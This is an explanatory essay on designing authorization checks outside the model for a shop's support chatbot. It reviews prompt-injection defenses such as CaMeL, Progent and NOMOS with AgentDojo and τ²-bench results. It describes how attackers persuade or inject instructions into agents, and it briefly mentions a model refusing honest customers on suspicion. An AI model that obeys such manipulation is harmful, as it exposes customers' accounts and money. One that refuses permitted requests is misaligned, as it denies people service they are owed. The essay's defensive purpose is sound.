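Better judgment can't make up for facts that Wren never collected. If two people send the same words from the home page, for example, a better model still can't determine which of them owns the account. A better model also wouldn't have fixed the faulty address check that Meta blamed for the Instagram takeovers.

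Models are therefore most likely to become reliable in cases where Wren often has the least need for them. A few lines of ordinary code can compare a delivery date with today's date, or a refund with a price.

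## Putting the check outside the model

Programmers were writing checks like these long before chatbots existed. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for computers shared by many people. One of them, complete mediation, is the rule behind per-call authorization and says that a system must check every access. To do this, the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also shouldn't rely on an earlier check for long, because a person's permission can change.

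Another of their principles is to refuse access by default and list the conditions for granting it, instead of allowing access by default and listing the exceptions. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because someone who is wrongly locked out will usually complain, while a mistake in a list of exceptions lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) apply a strict version of this to agents. They assume an attacker controls everything the model writes, and they call a system well governed only if the agent still can't exceed the authority someone gave it. By that standard, Wren's system prompt gives Ruth no protection, so Wren has to rebuild its tools.

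### Rebuilding the refund tool

Wren's current refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination from the model. The new one takes only the order number and the amount.

Ruth signs in and asks for her money back, and the model writes a refund call with her order number and the amount, $180. The runtime adds her customer number, which it gets from her session identifier. The model has no field for a customer number, so a stranger who convinces it that he is Ruth gains nothing.

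The tool then looks for the order among that customer's orders. If it isn't there, the tool returns "order not found", even if it belongs to another customer, so a stranger can't use the tool to find real order numbers. Next it compares the delivery date with today's date and adds the new refund to any earlier ones on the same order. Without that addition, Ruth could get $180 twice, since each refund alone is no more than she paid.

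Finally, the tool sends the refund to the card that paid for the lamp. Wren drops the gift-card option, because anyone with access to the chat could spend a code shown there. A thief who has stolen Ruth's session can now only send the refund to Ruth, so he has little reason to request one.

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate requires a payment to come with a one-time key from outside the model, so that software can recognize an accidentally repeated call and pay only once. ScopeGate also refuses the call if the check itself produces an error.

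The order lookup needs the same ownership check, which can take very little code. In τ²-bench's simulated airline, every tool call already passed through a single function, so *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added a check by replacing that function. That check covered only calls that change records, but Wren must also check calls that read them. If the lookup never returns Ruth's address to a stranger's session, the stranger can't talk the model into revealing it.

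Per-call authorization doesn't catch lies about facts missing from the records, a problem shops had before they had chatbots. Ruth could claim that a perfect lamp arrived cracked, and Wren's records would confirm the order, the price and the date but contain nothing about a crack. Wren could ask for a photograph, which is easy to fake, or for the lamp itself.

### Rebuilding the email-change tool

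Ruth can lose her account if the email address is wrong, so this tool needs more than an ownership check. In the new version, the model can start the process and explain it, but other software carries out every step.

| Step | What the software does | Whom it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Takes the account from the session and asks for the password again on a web page | A stranger in the chat, or someone who finds Ruth's laptop open |
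| Code | Sends a code to an email address or phone number already on file | Someone who has Ruth's password but neither her mailbox nor her phone |
| Warning | Alerts every contact on file and includes a link to cancel | Someone who controls one of her contacts but not all of them |
| Wait | Keeps the old address in force for three days | Someone who hopes to finish before Ruth reads the warning |

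The Instagram attackers would have failed at the second step, because Instagram sent its code to the address they had supplied. Wren can also send a message to the new address, but only to catch typos.

Ruth enters the code on the web page, not in the chat. The model never receives it, so nobody can persuade the model to accept a wrong code or repeat the right one.

During the three days, password resets still go to the old address. For a month afterward, Ruth can undo the change with a link in the warning. A thief who gets through every step may therefore control the account only briefly, although he can read whatever is in it meanwhile. Wren can reverse a change of address or cancel an unshipped order, but it can't undo telling someone where Ruth lives. So waiting periods and undo links suit changes to records, while disclosures need a strict check beforehand.

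All this delays honest customers. A three-day wait is very inconvenient for someone whose old mailbox closes tomorrow. Wren can limit the inconvenience by delaying only actions that could make someone lose their account, so Ruth can still buy a lamp or get a refund while she waits.

### Research designs and what they cost

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to limit an agent that has read untrusted text. One of their case studies is a furniture shop much like Wren. To stop one customer from acting on another's order, they suggest asking for credentials when the chatbot tries to act, or blocking it from every other customer's data for the whole session. Wren's new refund tool uses the second method.

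They consider keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture a larger problem. That was reasonable in 2025, when the famous cases were a one-dollar car and a rude poem. Since the Instagram takeovers, checking who owns an account looks much more important.

In the strictest design from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never sees the results. A customer can't talk it into anything that isn't on the list, but it also can't help with a request that the developers didn't foresee. In another design, the model turns a customer's request for a price into a database query, and software then deletes the customer's message, including any instruction to offer a huge discount, before the model writes its reply. The researchers argue for these designs but don't measure how well they work for a shop.

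*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that uses two models. One plans the work from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before each tool call.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write temporary rules for each task, such as permission to send messages only to Alice. Software then checks every tool call against the rules. The model can propose new rules as it learns more, and a program that solves logic problems determines whether they would permit anything the old ones did not. Stricter rules take effect immediately, but looser ones need approval. Only 6% of the proposed changes in the paper's tests were looser.

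*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from a company's written policy. A model translates each clause into a rule about particular tools, using a fixed list of conditions, and a program rejects or repairs rules that can't work. Software then decides whether each tool call may run, without using a model. It takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims.

Researchers tested all three designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as paying bills, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads.

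| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, main result | Nearly all failed | 84% → 77% |
| Progent, its authors' test | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, banking tasks, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, the same banking tasks | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

The last two rows come from the developers of one of the competing designs. They cover only 16 banking tasks, so the difference between the two designs in ordinary tasks completed could be due to chance. The drop in completed tasks compared with an unprotected agent also varies widely, from 3 to 32 percentage points across six set-ups of CaMeL, according to Yu and colleagues. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the drop "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. In AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging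 app Slack, a repair to one NOMOS rule reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

These results are less useful to Wren than they look, because in every test the user was honest and the attacker was someone else. In Wren's chat the stranger is the user, so CaMeL would plan how to carry out his request and Progent would write rules to permit it. One NOMOS banking rule allows payments to any account the user has named, so a thief could name his own. Wren can use the software that blocks the calls, but Wren needs rules based on the session and its own records.

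### Turning a written policy into code

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on the shop and airline in τ²-bench, which have their own written policies. The share of the agent's changes to records that violated the main clauses fell from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop. The airline agent also completed more tasks, apparently because software blocked forbidden changes that would have ruined them. In the shop, completion fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

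A missing confirmation from the customer accounted for 61% of the blocks at the airline and 84% in the shop. Requiring confirmation protects Ruth from an agent that acts before she has agreed, but it doesn't prevent fraud, because a thief would confirm his own request. The 66.3% figure also depends on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the agent's original violation rate was only 36.8%.

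Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write policies in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Wren's ownership rule could look like this:

Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not OwnsOrder(a)

The software must block a refund if the customer does not own the order. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring an approval at some point before a payment. Yu and colleagues report that this system raised successful trials on six selected τ²-bench tasks from 52 to 88 out of 90.

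Wren could instead use a second model to check each call. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the checking model reads the whole conversation and the company's policy, then returns the steps the agent still has to take. This raised the share of airline tasks that agents completed in all four trials by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. But when Yu and colleagues built their own version, conversations took 74% longer on average. By comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi's software check takes about 2.6 millionths of a second.

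A second model can apply rules that are hard to write as code, but the same lie may work on both models, as happened when Claudius's boss accepted forged board minutes. *ToolFence* (2026) gives its checking model better evidence by recording whether each value in a call came from the user, a tool or the agent's model. That should help against instructions hidden in a document. It helps less when the user is the attacker, because a stolen order number typed by the user would correctly be labeled "user".

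Companies that use common agent frameworks still have to add most of this protection themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none limits an agent's authority by default. They work for a company that sells such protection, but Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of frameworks.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources, names two main gaps: enforcement at the moment of the tool call, and a limit on the combined effect of many individually permitted calls. The second gap affects Wren even after it rebuilds its tools, since an agent allowed to issue one small refund may be able to issue a thousand.

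### Official and industry guidance

OWASP's advice on excessive agency resembles the design of Wren's new tools. It recommends running each tool with the user's own authority and letting the systems behind the tools decide whether an action is allowed. It also recommends removing functions and permissions the chatbot doesn't need and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions.

Under the simpler rule in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's article, the model gets only the customer's own privileges. This still allows account recovery, even though a locked-out customer is anonymous. On most websites, anyone can click "forgot password" and have a reset link sent to the address on file, so a chatbot can safely do the same for an anonymous visitor. It would exceed the visitor's privileges only if it let them choose where the link goes.

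In October 2025, seven months before it discovered the Instagram flaw, Meta published its own "Rule of Two" for agents. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or some other reliable check. A support agent that resets passwords for strangers has all three. Instagram's comparison of email addresses could have been that check if it had worked.

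The Rule of Two is easy to apply to a rough design, but it is too coarse for Wren. Almost any useful support agent has all three properties, so Wren will nearly always need an approval or a check. The rule gives little help in designing one, and OWASP's advice is more useful. Neither covers what evidence Wren should accept from someone who can no longer sign in, but NIST's digital identity guidelines do.

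### An owner who has lost every contact

Suppose Ruth has forgotten her password, changed her phone number and lost access to her old mailbox. Wren can't send her a code, and she can't complete any step of the new email-change tool.

Under NIST's guidelines, an owner can recover an account by using recovery codes saved earlier, receiving a code at an address the company has already validated, getting help from recovery contacts named in advance, or repeating the identity check from when the account was opened. The company should also notify the owner when someone recovers the account.

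Most of these require preparation, and Ruth made none for her lamp-shop account. She can't repeat an identity check either, because Wren never made one. But Wren has delivered a lamp to her home, so it can post a code there. A thief who has read her address on a parcel label would still have to get hold of the letter, though someone who lives with her could do that easily.

If Ruth has moved as well, Wren has nothing left to check. It could still let her request a new email address, send warnings to the old contacts and wait two weeks. Nobody will answer if Ruth is telling the truth, but if a thief is asking, the real Ruth will probably see a warning and object.

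Suppose 100 people a year make such a request and 10 of them are thieves. If the real owners stop eight of the thieves, Wren gives away two accounts and lets 90 owners back in after a two-week wait. Refusing everyone would save the two accounts but permanently lock out the 90 owners.

The wait works badly for accounts whose owners no longer read their old mail, and a thief can look for such accounts. It can also block the real owner. If Ruth lost her mailbox because someone broke into it, the intruder can object every time she asks. An objection should therefore send the case to a human agent rather than automatically decide it in favour of whoever controls the old address.

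The best choice depends on how much the owner would lose. Wren could reasonably refuse to recover Ruth's account and invite her to open a new one, since she would lose little more than a list of lamps. An Instagram user might lose ten years of photographs and the account that brings in customers, so Meta has much more reason to offer a slow recovery process with human agents. No design can restore every honest owner's account and stop every thief when neither has any evidence.

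### A refund that needs judgement

Ruth's lamp cracks on day 45, and she asks politely for an exception. A human shopkeeper might well agree because she is a good customer and the lamp should have lasted longer. The new refund tool blocks the refund because the 30-day limit has passed.

Wren can't foresee every case in which an exception would be fair, even if it writes more rules, such as allowing 60 days for anyone who has bought three lamps. It could instead let the model approve a limited amount of goodwill refunds, for example up to $25 per customer per year and $500 a week in total, with software enforcing both limits. If someone discovers a story that always works and posts it on Telegram, Wren loses at most $500 that week.

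The weekly total matters more than the limit per customer, because a thief may have many accounts. But thieves could use up the allowance by Tuesday and leave nothing for honest customers until the next week. Once it runs out, Wren can send requests to a human agent, which is slower but avoids automatically refusing Ruth because of what strangers did.

Ruth wants $180, so her request goes to a human agent anyway. The agent's screen should show the price, the delivery date and any earlier exceptions from Wren's records, and label Ruth's story as her own account. If the agent sees only the model's summary, a customer who has fooled the model may fool the agent too.

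*Agenra* (2026) describes a single-use approval that would suit this case. The reviewer approves one exact call, such as a $180 refund on this order to this card. If the model changes the amount, the approval no longer matches. A failed attempt also uses up the approval, so the model can't save it for later.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that brings human judgement into access decisions to discourage abuse. A prescript works only if the person has time to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on AgentDojo fell from 1.0% to zero when a person reviewed the rules, but a human agent near the end of a long shift may be less careful. Wren should therefore reserve human review for unusual cases and let software decide the routine ones.

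### A software check with a bug

Instagram's address check was outside the model, and it failed for at least 44 days. Ordinary software applies a check consistently, even if the check is wrong.

This happens easily when a model writes the rules. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the customer had been authenticated. If the researchers had used this rule, the agent could not have authenticated anyone.

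Another mistake was harder for a program to detect. A phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by running the rule over records of earlier conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

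Wren would soon hear about either mistake from angry customers, but a missing rule is much harder to notice. In the shop tests, 40 violations got past NOMOS, and 21 of them broke two clauses that its rules did not cover. One of those clauses limits where a refund can go, which is the kind of gap a thief looks for. The researchers' program for counting violations had also missed both clauses until they audited it.

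Mathematical guarantees don't help with a missing rule either. Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that their system enforces a policy, but they exclude cases where the policy itself permits something unsafe. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that Progent's guarantees also depend on correct and complete rules, and calls writing those rules by hand "error-prone".

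To find rules that are too loose, Wren has to attempt things that should fail, because replaying honest conversations can only reveal rules that are too strict. Every night, a test program could try to refund a test order from the wrong account and send a reset code to an unknown address. It should call the tools directly, because if the model refused the request, the check would go untested. If any attempt succeeds, Wren can switch off the tool before many customers lose their accounts.

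Wren can also make its safeguards independent of one another, just as Instagram's two-factor authentication was independent of the faulty recovery tool. If a separate program warns the old contacts, a bug in the code check won't stop the warnings. An alert on the number of address changes per day could reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for.

### The work that remains for the model

The model still handles the conversation. If Ruth doesn't know her order number, she can write that she wants to return "the lamp I bought for my mother", and the model can find the likely one among her own orders. It can ask for missing details, explain the 30-day rule in French and describe what will happen during the three-day wait. When NOMOS blocks a call, it returns the relevant clause to the model, which can explain the refusal and suggest an alternative.

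The model can also detect warning signs that Wren's rules don't cover. A customer may give two different versions of how the lamp broke, or ask several times how long the warning takes to arrive. Progent's treatment of new rules suggests a safe way to use these signs. The model can add a delay or call a human agent if a conversation looks suspicious, but it can never remove a check because a customer seems honest. A thief who persuades the model to trust him therefore gets only what the software would have allowed anyway.

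A suspicious model can also refuse honest requests, as GPT-5.4 did, so Wren shouldn't let the model reject a customer on suspicion alone. The model can instead pass the case to a human agent, along with the conversation and the relevant records, so that Ruth doesn't have to start again.

None of these safeguards prevents the model from writing something false. Progent and NOMOS check tool calls, but the model can make a promise in the chat without calling a tool. Wren can have the refund tool display its own confirmation, with the amount and the card, so Ruth doesn't have to rely on the model to tell her the refund was sent. For common policy questions, Wren can show the exact text of the rule beside the model's explanation. A link alone may not be enough, since Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule and the airline still had to pay.
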